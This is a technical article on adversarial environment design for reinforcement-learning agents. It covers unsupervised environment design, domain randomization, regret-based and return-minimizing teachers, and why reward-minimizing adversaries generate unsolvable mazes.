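# Adversarial environment design for robust reinforcement-learning agents

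## Training environments with adjustable parameters

In adversarial environment design, an algorithm chooses the situations in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains, looking for ones that expose the agent's weaknesses. Such an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Environment design aims to make the agent robust, meaning that it still does its job in situations it wasn't prepared for. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) gave the general problem its usual name, unsupervised environment design (UED), and papers from 2026 still start from its formal set-up.

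### An agent in a maze

The navigation task in that paper will serve as a running example. An agent stands on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. One is the goal, and up to 50 hold more walls. At each time step the agent turns or moves, and an episode (one attempt at the maze) ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. The *reward* in this maze is zero until the agent reaches the goal at step M, and then 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where T is the maximum length of an episode. With T at 250 steps, an agent that reaches the goal at step 25 earns 0.91, and one that reaches it at step 200 earns 0.28.

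The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Dennis and colleagues used γ = 0.995, so the reward of 0.91 at step 25 contributes about 0.80 to the return and the reward of 0.28 at step 200 only about 0.10. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the undiscounted sum may not exist if an episode can go on for ever, so researchers either cap the number of steps or discount. Because the policy or the environment can be random, researchers compare policies by their *expected* return. U(π, θ) denotes the expected return of policy π in maze θ.

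The agent receives only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces, so the maze is *partially observable*. Two corridors on opposite sides of the grid can produce the same observation but require opposite turns. A policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot tell them apart, so Dennis and colleagues gave their agents recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The standard formal description of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of sets of states, actions and observations, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function, a reward function and a discount factor.

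### Levels and the space they come from

An agent that trains in a single maze can do very well by memorizing one route that is useless in any other maze. Kirk and colleagues criticize much deep reinforcement learning research for testing policies on exactly the environment they trained on, and say the resulting policies perform badly after even slight changes to that environment.

The designer therefore leaves some parameters free, which in the maze are the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Setting all of them gives one fully specified environment, called a *level* in the literature. The *level space*, written Θ, is the set of all levels the parameters allow, and θ is one level in that set. By a rough count, the maze has more than 10^47 levels, since the start can go on any of 169 tiles, the goal on any of the other 168, and up to 50 walls on the remaining 167. In many of these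 levels, walls cut the goal off from the start.

Dennis and colleagues call such an unfinished environment an *underspecified POMDP*, or UPOMDP. It is a POMDP with an added set of parameters, Θ, and its transition function depends on which θ is chosen from that set. Fixing θ gives an ordinary POMDP, which is why *COvolve* (2026) describes a UPOMDP as a set of POMDPs. Details vary between papers. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, θ determines the reward function as well as the transitions.

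The original definition is slightly more general than the maze needs, because it allows the parameters to change at every time step. For example, θ could be a push that a simulated robot receives while it walks, and a level would then be a whole sequence of pushes. Kirk and colleagues use a related formalism, the contextual Markov decision process, in which the parameters stay fixed during an episode. They also state explicitly whether the agent observes the parameters. In the maze, the agent doesn't observe them and has to work out which level it is in by moving around.

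### Student, teacher and the levels nobody listed

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a bin in a warehouse. Its engineers can specify what may vary, such as where the objects are and whether they lie on top of one another. They probably cannot say how often each arrangement will occur, and they will not think of every awkward one. The maze presents the same problem. Θ takes only a few lines to write down, but nobody can list the particular mazes the agent will one day face, and with 10^47 candidates the agent cannot train on all of them. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose the training levels.

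The literature divides the work between a *student* and a *teacher*. The student is the agent in training, and it tries to raise its return on whatever levels it gets. The teacher is the process that supplies the levels, and it may be a neural network with its own reward, a search procedure, or a random number generator. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a game in which the teacher proposes the levels that maximize some score. If the score is constant, all levels are equally good and the teacher samples at random.

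A teacher is a function Λ that takes the student's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels, Λ(π). Dennis and colleagues call this function an environment policy. Training starts with a student that acts at random. The training loop draws levels from Λ(π), trains the student on them, and repeats with the updated π until the policy converges or the computing budget runs out.

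After training, the student is tested on *zero-shot transfer*, its performance on levels it has never seen, without further training on them. Kirk and colleagues define it by choosing one set of levels for training and another for testing, and asking for the policy with the highest expected return on the test set. Their standard example is Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, where agents usually train on 200 fixed levels of a game and are tested on the full range. The training levels are a random sample from the test distribution. Dennis and colleagues also set a harder test, using hand-built labyrinths that random placement of walls would almost never produce.

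Kirk and colleagues justify the zero-shot requirement by arguing that current agents learn too slowly, and make too many dangerous mistakes along the way, to do much of their learning in the real world. They add that in high-stakes uses someone may have to verify or audit the policy, and would have to do so again after each update.

If the training and test levels can differ in arbitrary ways, improving an agent's performance in some settings may damage it in others, so no single rule for choosing levels should be expected to work everywhere. Any rule a teacher uses therefore depends on an assumption about which levels matter.

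### Three rules for choosing

Decision theorists had studied this kind of bet long before anyone trained a neural network. Gray, in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, lists what defines the situation: the outcome depends on the state of the world, the decision-maker knows the outcome of each action in each state, and the decision-maker does not know how likely the states are. For the maze, read "policy" for action, "level" for state and "return" for outcome. (The middle condition is generous, since in practice one has to run a policy to learn its return.)

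Three classical rules for such choices correspond to three kinds of teacher. One of them needs the notion of *regret*, the gap between the best return any policy could get in a level and the return this policy gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

| Levels the teacher supplies | Classical rule | Policy the rule selects | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: Λ(π) is uniform over Θ | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | argmax over π of the average over θ of U(π, θ) | Treat all levels as equally likely and take the policy with the highest average return. |
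| Lowest return: argmin over θ of U(π, θ) | Maximin (Wald) | argmax over π of min over θ of U(π, θ) | Take the policy whose worst return on any level is highest. |
| Highest regret: argmax over θ of Regret(π, θ) | Minimax regret (Savage) | argmin over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ) | Take the policy whose largest shortfall from the best possible return is smallest. |

Training on random levels is called *domain randomization*. A teacher that searches for levels with the lowest return is a *return-minimizing adversary*. The literature calls this a "minimax adversary", although the student's side of the problem is maximin. The terms have never been consistent. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, calls Wald's 1945 rule the minimax criterion and credits minimax regret to both Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951). Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied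 such criteria axiomatically, and Dennis and colleagues took their labels for the rules from Milnor.

A made-up example shows that the rules can disagree completely. Suppose there are only three levels (two open rooms and a winding maze) and three policies. One policy heads straight across open floor, one follows walls, and one is a compromise between the two.

| Policy | Room, goal left | Room, goal right | Winding maze | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
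|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | **0.53** | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wall-following | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.37 | **0.3** | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 | **0.3** |

The principle of insufficient reason picks the direct policy, maximin picks wall-following, and minimax regret picks the compromise. The best return is 0.8 in either room and 0.5 in the winding maze, so the compromise is never more than 0.3 below the best return, while each of the other two policies is 0.5 below it in at least one environment.

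Unlike the lowest return and the highest regret, the average depends on how the designer counts levels. If the designer treats the two open rooms as one level, the lowest returns and highest regrets stay the same, but all three averages become 0.4 and the direct policy loses its lead. Laplace's rule can therefore violate the principle that splitting a state into two duplicates should not alter a preference, which *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) calls State-Individuation Invariance. When a teacher samples levels "uniformly at random", the distribution likewise depends on how the parameters are written down.

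### Every reasonable ranking corresponds to a teacher

The match between decision rules and teachers extends well beyond three cases. In an appendix, Dennis and colleagues prove that environment design and decisions under ignorance are very nearly the same problem.

Their argument needs one definition. Policy B *totally dominates* policy A if B's return on its worst level is higher than A's return on its best level. Preferring A to B would then be perverse, and a ranking of policies "respects total domination" if it never does so. Now take any ranking that respects total domination and that also ties two policies whenever both are certain to get the same return. The theorem is that some teacher Λ reproduces this ranking exactly: order the policies by their expected return on the levels that Λ assigns to each of them, and the given ranking comes back. The converse holds too. (The proof covers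 deterministic policies in a finite UPOMDP.)

Λ may assign a different distribution of levels to each policy, so a teacher can adjust each policy's expected return separately. By mixing levels where a policy does well with levels where it does badly, the teacher can set that return to any value between the policy's worst and its best. The teacher can therefore work up the ranking from the bottom, giving each policy an expected return slightly above those of the policies ranked below it. This can fail only if a policy's best return is lower than the worst return of a policy ranked below it, which cannot happen in a ranking that respects total domination.

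In the three-level example, minimax regret ranks the compromise first and ties the other two policies. A teacher can reproduce this ranking by giving each policy a different mix of levels. The compromise gets an open room 75% of the time and the winding maze 25%, for an expected return of 0.5. The direct policy gets an open room 37.5% of the time and the winding maze otherwise, while the wall-follower gets only open rooms, and both have an expected return of 0.3. Each expected return equals 0.8 minus the policy's highest regret. Dennis and colleagues build a teacher for minimax regret in general the same way. They mix a policy's highest-regret level with a baseline distribution, in proportions that make the policy's expected return fall as its highest regret rises.

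As stated, the theorem has a minor exception in a boundary case. If A returns 0 or 0.5 depending on the level and B returns 0.5 or 1, B does not quite totally dominate A, so a ranking may put A strictly first. But no mixture of levels can raise A's average return above 0.5 or lower B's below it. Requiring the ranking to respect such near-domination as well would rule this case out.

A larger limitation is that the theorem is about ranking finished policies and does not guarantee that a student in training will find the top-ranked one. The teacher it constructs also differs from the one in the table, which always supplies the highest-regret level. When each of the three policies is scored by its return on its own highest-regret level, wall-following comes first with 0.3, ahead of the compromise with 0.2. The argument linking the table's simpler teacher to minimax regret comes from game theory.

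### What it means for the game to settle

A *Nash equilibrium*, which John Nash defined in 1950, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. For example, suppose the student starts in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end and can't see either end, while a teacher places the goal to keep the student's return low. If the student always tries the left end first, the teacher puts the goal on the right. When the student learns to go right, the teacher moves the goal to the left, so no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. At equilibrium, both choose left or right with equal probability.

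With a teacher that seeks high regret, the game takes the form that *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) writes as

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

The student can minimize regret without computing it, by maximizing its return. The best achievable return on any given level is fixed, so any increase in the student's return there lowers its regret by the same amount. Dennis and colleagues showed that if the student and teacher reach equilibrium, the student's policy is a minimax-regret policy.

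Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning process that meets a short list of basic requirements converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may not converge, and their guarantee applies only once the student and teacher have reached equilibrium.

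## Domain randomization: training on random environments

The simplest teacher draws every level from one fixed distribution, regardless of how the student performs. Only the student learns, so there is no game between student and teacher that might fail to converge. Roboticists use domain randomization widely, and much of the evidence for it comes from physical robots.

### A new level for every episode

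In domain randomization, the designer chooses a fixed distribution of levels before training. The usual training loop then draws a new level from this distribution at the start of every episode. In the maze, Dennis and colleagues placed the agent, the goal and the walls uniformly at random.

If ν denotes the distribution, the procedure looks for the policy

argmax over π of E[θ ~ ν] U(π, θ)

which is the policy with the highest expected return on levels drawn from ν. A uniform ν is common, but any distribution will do as long as it ignores the student. Because the best achievable return in each level is fixed, the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret.

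Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) stress in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that the best policy for this objective generally needs memory. A walking robot that remembers its last few steps can infer from its slipping that the floor is wet, and shorten its stride.

### From camera images to a Rubik's cube

Dennis and colleagues credit domain randomization to a 1997 paper by Nick Jakobi on evolutionary robotics. It became popular twenty years later as a way to train robots in simulation. No simulator matches the physical machine exactly, so a policy that relies on the simulator's friction or colours may fail outside it. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried to overcome this "reality gap" by varying the simulator so much that the real world would look like one more variation. They randomized the textures,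 lights, camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects on a table.

Tobin and colleagues' network was an object detector trained on labelled images rather than rewards. It located objects in real webcam photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them amid clutter. In simulated images, the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Tobin and colleagues acknowledge that Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a real quadrotor with a control policy trained in a simulator with varied scenes.

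The best-known result is from OpenAI. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy to control a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. In earlier work the team had set the range of each simulator parameter manually, which took a lot of tuning, but here they used *automatic domain randomization*, which adjusts the ranges during training.

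Each parameter, such as the cube's size, starts at a single value. The algorithm repeatedly picks a parameter at random, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the other parameters from their own ranges, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. It moves the end outwards if the average is above an upper threshold and inwards if the average is below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with the 9.8 m/s² that the real hand would experience.

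The best policy trained for months on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials on the real hand, it completed at least half of a difficult scramble six times and the whole scramble twice. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors to track the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from the automatic ranges. After two weeks of training, neither the automatic nor the hand-set ranges produced a policy that could get halfway through the task. The clearest comparison uses a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, with equal training time for both methods. Training with automatic ranges gave an average of 13.3 consecutive successes out of a possible 50 on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the hand-set ranges. But the team had changed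 the robot and the simulator since choosing the hand-set ranges and had not retuned those ranges. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 averaged only 4.0 on the new set-up. The comparison is therefore good evidence that automatic ranges avoid the need for retuning, but weaker evidence that they work better than well-chosen fixed ranges.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges as wide as those the algorithm had reached. Learning took longer on wider ranges, and widening the ranges gradually was faster than training on any of the fixed ones. Automatic domain randomization is not strictly domain randomization, because the distribution depends on the student's performance, but the algorithm still draws each parameter independently and uniformly within the current ranges.

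### How wide to make the ranges

Randomization is now standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control, according to *FADA* (2026), a paper on adapting humanoid controllers. *AdaptManip* (2026) used a typical recipe to teach a humanoid to lift and carry boxes. It varied the robot's mass, the ground friction, the motor gains and the box's size and weight, and added random pushes and sensor noise. Each policy took about a day to train on one graphics card and ran on the real robot without further tuning.

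A policy trained without domain randomization can do well in simulation and still fail on the physical robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained without it stayed upright in simulation about as often as the others, but on the physical bicycle, such policies shook violently and fell at once.

Too much randomization also hurts performance, because one policy must control very different machines and tends to become cautious on all of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three range widths on a humanoid walking at a commanded speed. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ranges. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues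 (2026) tried five widths with three learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks. They found that the effect of width depended on the task, the algorithm and how far the test conditions were from the training conditions.

The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as is practical and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) provide some support for this with a simulated pendulum of unknown mass and length. With no measurements and no randomization, the policy's return was −771 (closer to zero is better). Randomizing over the full plausible range, which included the true values, raised it only to −749. Using ten measured runs of the pendulum, with no randomization, raised it to −344.

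Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that this was close to the best case for measurement, since only two numbers were unknown and the simulator had exactly the right equations. They expect randomization to be more useful on real robots, which have slack gears and delays that no setting of mass and length can reproduce.

### What a good average guarantees

Chen and colleagues study theoretically when randomization works. They analyze the "sim-to-real gap", which is the regret that a policy trained with randomization incurs in the one level that matches reality.

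Suppose there are M equally likely levels, and some policy has regret of at most C in every one. The policy with the highest average return has the lowest average regret, so its average regret is also at most C, and its total regret over the M levels is at most M × C. Since regret is never negative, this policy's regret in any single level, including whichever one turns out to be the real environment, is at most M × C.

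Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small C, which explores to work out which level it is in. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the gap grows only with the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy with memory, that the real environment is in the level space, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, which is not true of a robot that can fall off a cliff.

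The same argument covers unequal probabilities. If a group of levels has total probability p, the average regret within that group is at most C/p, which is a weak bound when p is tiny. Robotics often avoids this problem because its parameters are mostly continuous. An engineer who draws a friction coefficient uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 gets plenty of levels near a true value of 0.9. A maze, by contrast, consists of many separate choices that have to fit together, and random draws seldom produce a combination that does.

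### Structured levels are rare

Suppose that each tile of the grid independently contains a wall with probability 0.25, which is close to what 50 randomly placed walls on 169 tiles produce. Consider a straight wall seven tiles long, in a given position, with a single gap in a given place. Six tiles must have walls and one must be open, so the probability is

0.25⁶ × 0.75 ≈ 0.00018

or about one level in 5,500. A wall across all 13 tiles of the grid, again with one gap, has a probability of 0.25¹² × 0.75, or about one in 22 million. There are 338 such walls, counting every row, column and position of the gap, but even then only about one level in 66,000 contains one. Two full-length walls that cross to form four rooms, with a given doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms, need 21 walls and 4 gaps in the right places. Their probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

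Adding more walls would not solve the problem. The seven-tile pattern is most likely when each tile has a wall with probability 6/7, which raises the pattern's probability to almost 6%. But walls then fill about six out of every seven tiles, and the student can hardly move.

Rare levels also contribute almost nothing to the objective. Returns in the maze lie between 0 and 1, so failing every level with the seven-tile wall would lower a student's average return by at most 0.00018. The student may still learn to handle such walls if the skills it needs in ordinary levels carry over. In tests by Dennis and colleagues, skills carried over to random mazes with unfamiliar numbers of walls but not to long winding routes. Agents trained with domain randomization solved none of their trials in two hand-built mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. Rarity can also affect which goal an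 agent learns to pursue, if only a few unusual levels reveal the one the designer intended.

A designer who knows that corridors matter can write a generator that builds them, but this works only for structures the designer thinks of.

### A high average can include certain failure

Even when no level is rare, the policy with the highest average return may always fail on one of them. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels and six policies, where a return of 75 or more is a success and a return of 0 or less is a failure.

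| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **80** |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **80** |
| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | **80** |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | **80** |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | **80** |

Policy A succeeds on every level, but domain randomization with equally likely levels ranks each of the other five policies higher, even though each is certain to fail on at least one level.

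No other fixed distribution would give A the highest expected return. If level 1 has probability p₁, policy B's expected return is 100 × (1 − p₁), and the same formula holds for C to F, using the probability of the level each one fails. The five probabilities add up to 1, so the expected returns of these five policies always average 80. At least one of them therefore gets 80 or more, while A gets 75.

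Preferring 80 to 75 is correct if the returns measure everything the designer cares about and the levels really are equally likely. If a failure means a broken robot, a return of 0 probably understates the damage. Setting failures to −100 would lower the average of policies B to F to 60, so A would have the highest average under equal probabilities. But the designer then has to choose the penalty for failure in advance, and if a level is rare enough, even a large penalty hardly changes the average.

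### When random levels are the right choice

Domain randomization takes little computation because it needs no second agent, no search for difficult levels and no record of past scores. Thousands of simulators can draw their own levels in parallel. Training is also comparatively stable because the student's objective stays the same throughout. Random sampling introduces no estimation error into the choice of levels, whereas a teacher that selects levels for high regret has to estimate the best achievable return. That return is usually unknown, and a bad estimate can fill training with useless levels.

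Randomization is the right method when the designer knows how often each level will occur in use and cares about average performance. Sampling levels at those frequencies makes the expected return in training match the expected return in deployment, whereas a teacher that concentrates on difficult levels trains the student for a different mixture. Dennis and colleagues accept that automatic environment design may be unnecessary in games and other settings where the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can list all the important cases.

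The distribution ν doesn't have to match the true one exactly either. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the probability ν gives to any set of levels is within 0.05 of the true probability. Every policy's average return under ν is then within 0.05 of its true average. The policy that is best under ν can therefore fall short of the truly best policy by at most 0.10, because its average under ν may be up to 0.05 too high and the truly best policy's up to 0.05 too low. Even without such knowledge of the distribution, randomization matched newer methods that choose levels adaptively in some later experiments.

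## Why adversaries that minimize reward produce unsolvable environments

Domain randomization gives rare levels almost no weight, even if the student does very badly in them. The obvious correction is to have the teacher look for the levels where the student's return is lowest. Control engineers have long designed for the worst case, and this works when something limits the worst case to one the system can survive. A maze has no such limit, so the teacher can make the task impossible by adding a few walls.

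### Planning for the worst dynamics

In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer does not know the exact transition probabilities and specifies a set of possible ones, called the *uncertainty set*. The designer then selects a policy by applying the maximin rule to the members of this set instead of to levels.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a patch of ice or take a detour. Crossing earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the probability of success is between 0.6 and 0.9. The detour always earns 0.7. If all probabilities in the range are equally likely, crossing earns 0.75 on average, so the robot should cross. A robot that uses maximin assumes the lowest probability, under which crossing earns 0.6 on average, so it takes the detour.

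If there are only a few states, dynamic programming can find the robust policy by working backwards from the end of the episode and assuming the worst transition probabilities at each step. Simulated robots have far too many states for this. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained a second neural network to find the bad cases.

They observed that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction affects the robot much like a push against its foot. So they trained an adversary to push the robot instead of listing every way in which friction or mass might differ. At every time step, the robot and the adversary both observe the state and act, and the adversary receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two, with one network fixed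 while the other learns. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the adversary could push only the foot. It learned to push horizontally while the robot was in the air, and to reduce the foot's grip when it touched the ground.

For each of four locomotion tasks, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with the adversary and 50 without. The policies trained with the adversary had higher average returns, even in tests without it. The best policies differed less. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 on a two-legged "half-cheetah" and from 5,418 to 5,854 on a walker, but made almost no difference on the hopper or a swimming robot. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when mass and friction changed.

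These adversaries could apply only limited force. According to the same paper, an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

### Why sealed mazes pay best

For a teacher that builds mazes, the trouble follows from three premises.

1. The teacher's reward is the negative of the student's return, −U(π, θ).
2. The level space contains mazes in which no policy can reach the goal.
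3. The return in those mazes is 0, and no maze can give a lower return.

An unsolvable maze therefore always earns the teacher the highest reward available. A solvable maze could earn as much if the student were certain to fail. But the usual neural-network policy gives every action at least a small probability, so the student has some chance of reaching the goal in any maze that it could solve within the time limit. Its expected return there is slightly above 0, which makes the unsolvable maze strictly better for the teacher, and the gap widens as the student improves.

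Unsolvable mazes are also easy to build. The teacher has 50 walls to place, and two are enough to seal off a goal in a corner of the grid.

### A useless objective and a missing learning signal

Unsolvable levels would undermine the maximin objective even if training worked perfectly. If the set of levels Θ contains even one unsolvable maze, every policy has a lowest return of 0, so maximin ranks all policies equally, including one that never moves.

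In the earlier example with two open rooms and a winding maze, the wall-following policy was best under maximin because its lowest return, 0.3, was the highest of the three. If we add a sealed maze, where every policy gets 0, their lowest returns all tie at 0. Each policy's highest regret stays the same, because the best possible return in the sealed maze is also 0, so every policy has zero regret there.

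Unsolvable levels can also stop the student from learning. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the actions from better episodes more likely and those from worse episodes less likely. If every episode earns 0, none is better than another, so the algorithm can't determine which actions to favor. This can also happen in solvable levels if the goal is so hard to reach that the student never gets there by chance. If the teacher mixed sealed mazes with many easy mazes, the student would have enough to learn from, but the maximin objective would still be useless.

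Maximin can fail even when returns don't tie. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two levels, where only the return of 100 is a success.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | **1** |

Neither policy succeeds in level 2. Policy B succeeds in level 1, the only level where success is possible, but maximin picks A because A's worst-case reward is 0 and B's is −1. The −1 could represent the energy a robot wastes by attempting an impossible task. Choosing A avoids that one-point loss in level 2 but gives up 100 points in level 1.

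Convergence would not help here. If the teacher always supplies level 2, the student does best by playing A, and against A the teacher cannot gain by switching to level 1. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which the student fails the solvable level. Under domain randomization, the student would pick B as long as level 1 had a probability above 1/101.

### The hardest level sets the standard

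*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Each level has a highest achievable return, and v is the lowest of these across all levels. There is a maximin policy that, in every level where more than v is achievable, gets only the smallest achievable return that is at least v.

Maximin scores a policy only by its lowest return, so doing better on other levels does not raise its score. If the level space includes sealed mazes, v is 0, and a policy that never reaches the goal counts as optimal, as does one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, and it shows only that maximin allows such a policy, not that training will find one.

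Removing the sealed mazes reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose every maze is solvable and the slowest one takes 80 steps at best. With the reward and discounting described earlier, the best return in that maze is about 0.48. A maximin policy could then take 80 steps to finish a maze that can be finished in 10, where the best return is about 0.92.

### What happened in experiments

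Dennis and colleagues tested what happens when the adversary becomes too strong, using a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that added torques to its joints. The adversary's torque was initially limited to a tenth of the robot's own strength. Over 300 training iterations they raised this limit to the robot's full strength, and then continued training. The return fell to zero and stayed there, even though the adversary observed only the time step and not the robot's posture. The resulting policy also did badly in tests with different masses and friction. A teacher rewarded for regret, with the same torque available, kept the task feasible.

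That experiment is little evidence against adversaries with a well-chosen limit, such as those of Pinto and colleagues, but it does confirm that the limit was essential.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. They took methods that store high-scoring levels in a buffer and train the student on them repeatedly. These methods normally score levels by estimated regret, but here the score was the negative of the student's latest average return. When the cheese was in a corner, about 18% of randomly generated mazes were unsolvable. In the buffers, the figure was around 80% for most of the training distributions tested. (With the cheese in a random position, only about 7% of generated mazes were unsolvable, since a corner is easier to wall off.)

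The students trained this way did badly in every kind of maze, including the common ones with the cheese in its usual place. The buffers had quickly filled with levels where the students' estimated return was zero, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the students failed mainly because they had no reward to learn from. That would explain why the solvable fifth of the buffer did not help the students, who were probably earning nothing there either. The experiment did not separate the effect of missing reward from that of the flaw in the objective.

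The learning signal can disappear even when the teacher isn't rewarded for making unsolvable levels. In another test, Dennis and colleagues had a maze-building teacher go through the grid tile by tile and decide whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, instead of choosing a location for each object. The average length of the mazes that students solved dropped from about 15 steps to about 2. According to the paper, this was probably because the untrained teacher's random choices mostly produced impossible mazes, so neither the student nor the teacher received a useful signal.

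### Limiting the adversary's strength

The simplest remedy is to limit what the adversary can do. Researchers often set the limit by trial and error. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for instance, describes tuning the size of the disturbances until the agent got enough adversarial training but could still match its normal performance.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a disturbance of the maximum allowed size is almost always the adversary's best choice in a zero-sum game. The paper therefore adds a second, cooperative reward that the adversary earns for weak disturbances. While the driving agent is still fragile, weak disturbances earn the adversary the most total reward. As the agent becomes more robust, weak ones harm it less, and stronger ones start to earn more.

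Other methods increase the difficulty on a schedule. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) introduced one called QARL, which rewards both players for keeping some randomness in their actions. Changing the weight of this reward during training makes the adversary gradually more rational, and so more dangerous.

Recent work still reports the problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded the states that a simulated walker visited during adversarial training. Many were close to failure, with the torso low and tilted and almost no forward speed. Their method, RACER, adds a risk term R(s) to the game and gives the adversary the reward

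−(r + R(s))

where r is the robot's reward in state s. R(s) grows as the robot crosses designer-specified danger thresholds, for example when its torso drops too low. The adversary thus loses reward for keeping the robot in a fragile state. On the walker, weakening attacks in risky states gave higher returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening them there badly destabilized training. RACER also makes a separate change to the learning algorithm, penalizing large disagreements between the two networks that estimate future reward.

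Wu and colleagues tested the finished policies by freezing them and training a new adversary against each one. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | Original adversarial method | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | **300 ± 47** |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | **190 ± 191** |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | **310 ± 27** |
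| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | **498.5 ± 0.3** |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but the evidence for any single task is weak because there were only five runs and the results varied widely. RACER also needs a designer who knows which situations are dangerous.

None of these limits carries over well to mazes. An agent can usually survive a small push, but the number of walls in a maze is a poor measure of its difficulty. Two walls can make the goal unreachable, while 50 can leave the route to it clear.

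### Screening the levels

A *solvability filter* discards impossible levels before the student sees them. This is easy in a grid maze, where a shortest-path algorithm can check whether a route exists. In most other environments, finding out whether a level is solvable means solving it. Even with a perfect filter, the best achievable return still varies between levels, as in the 80-step example, and some levels that pass are far too hard for the current student.

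Some methods avoid needing a separate solver by using the agents in training. In *minimal criterion coevolution*, a population of mazes evolves alongside a population of maze-solvers, and a new maze survives only if at least one current solver can solve it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, object that this rule rejects a maze that is slightly too hard for the current solvers, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little practice.

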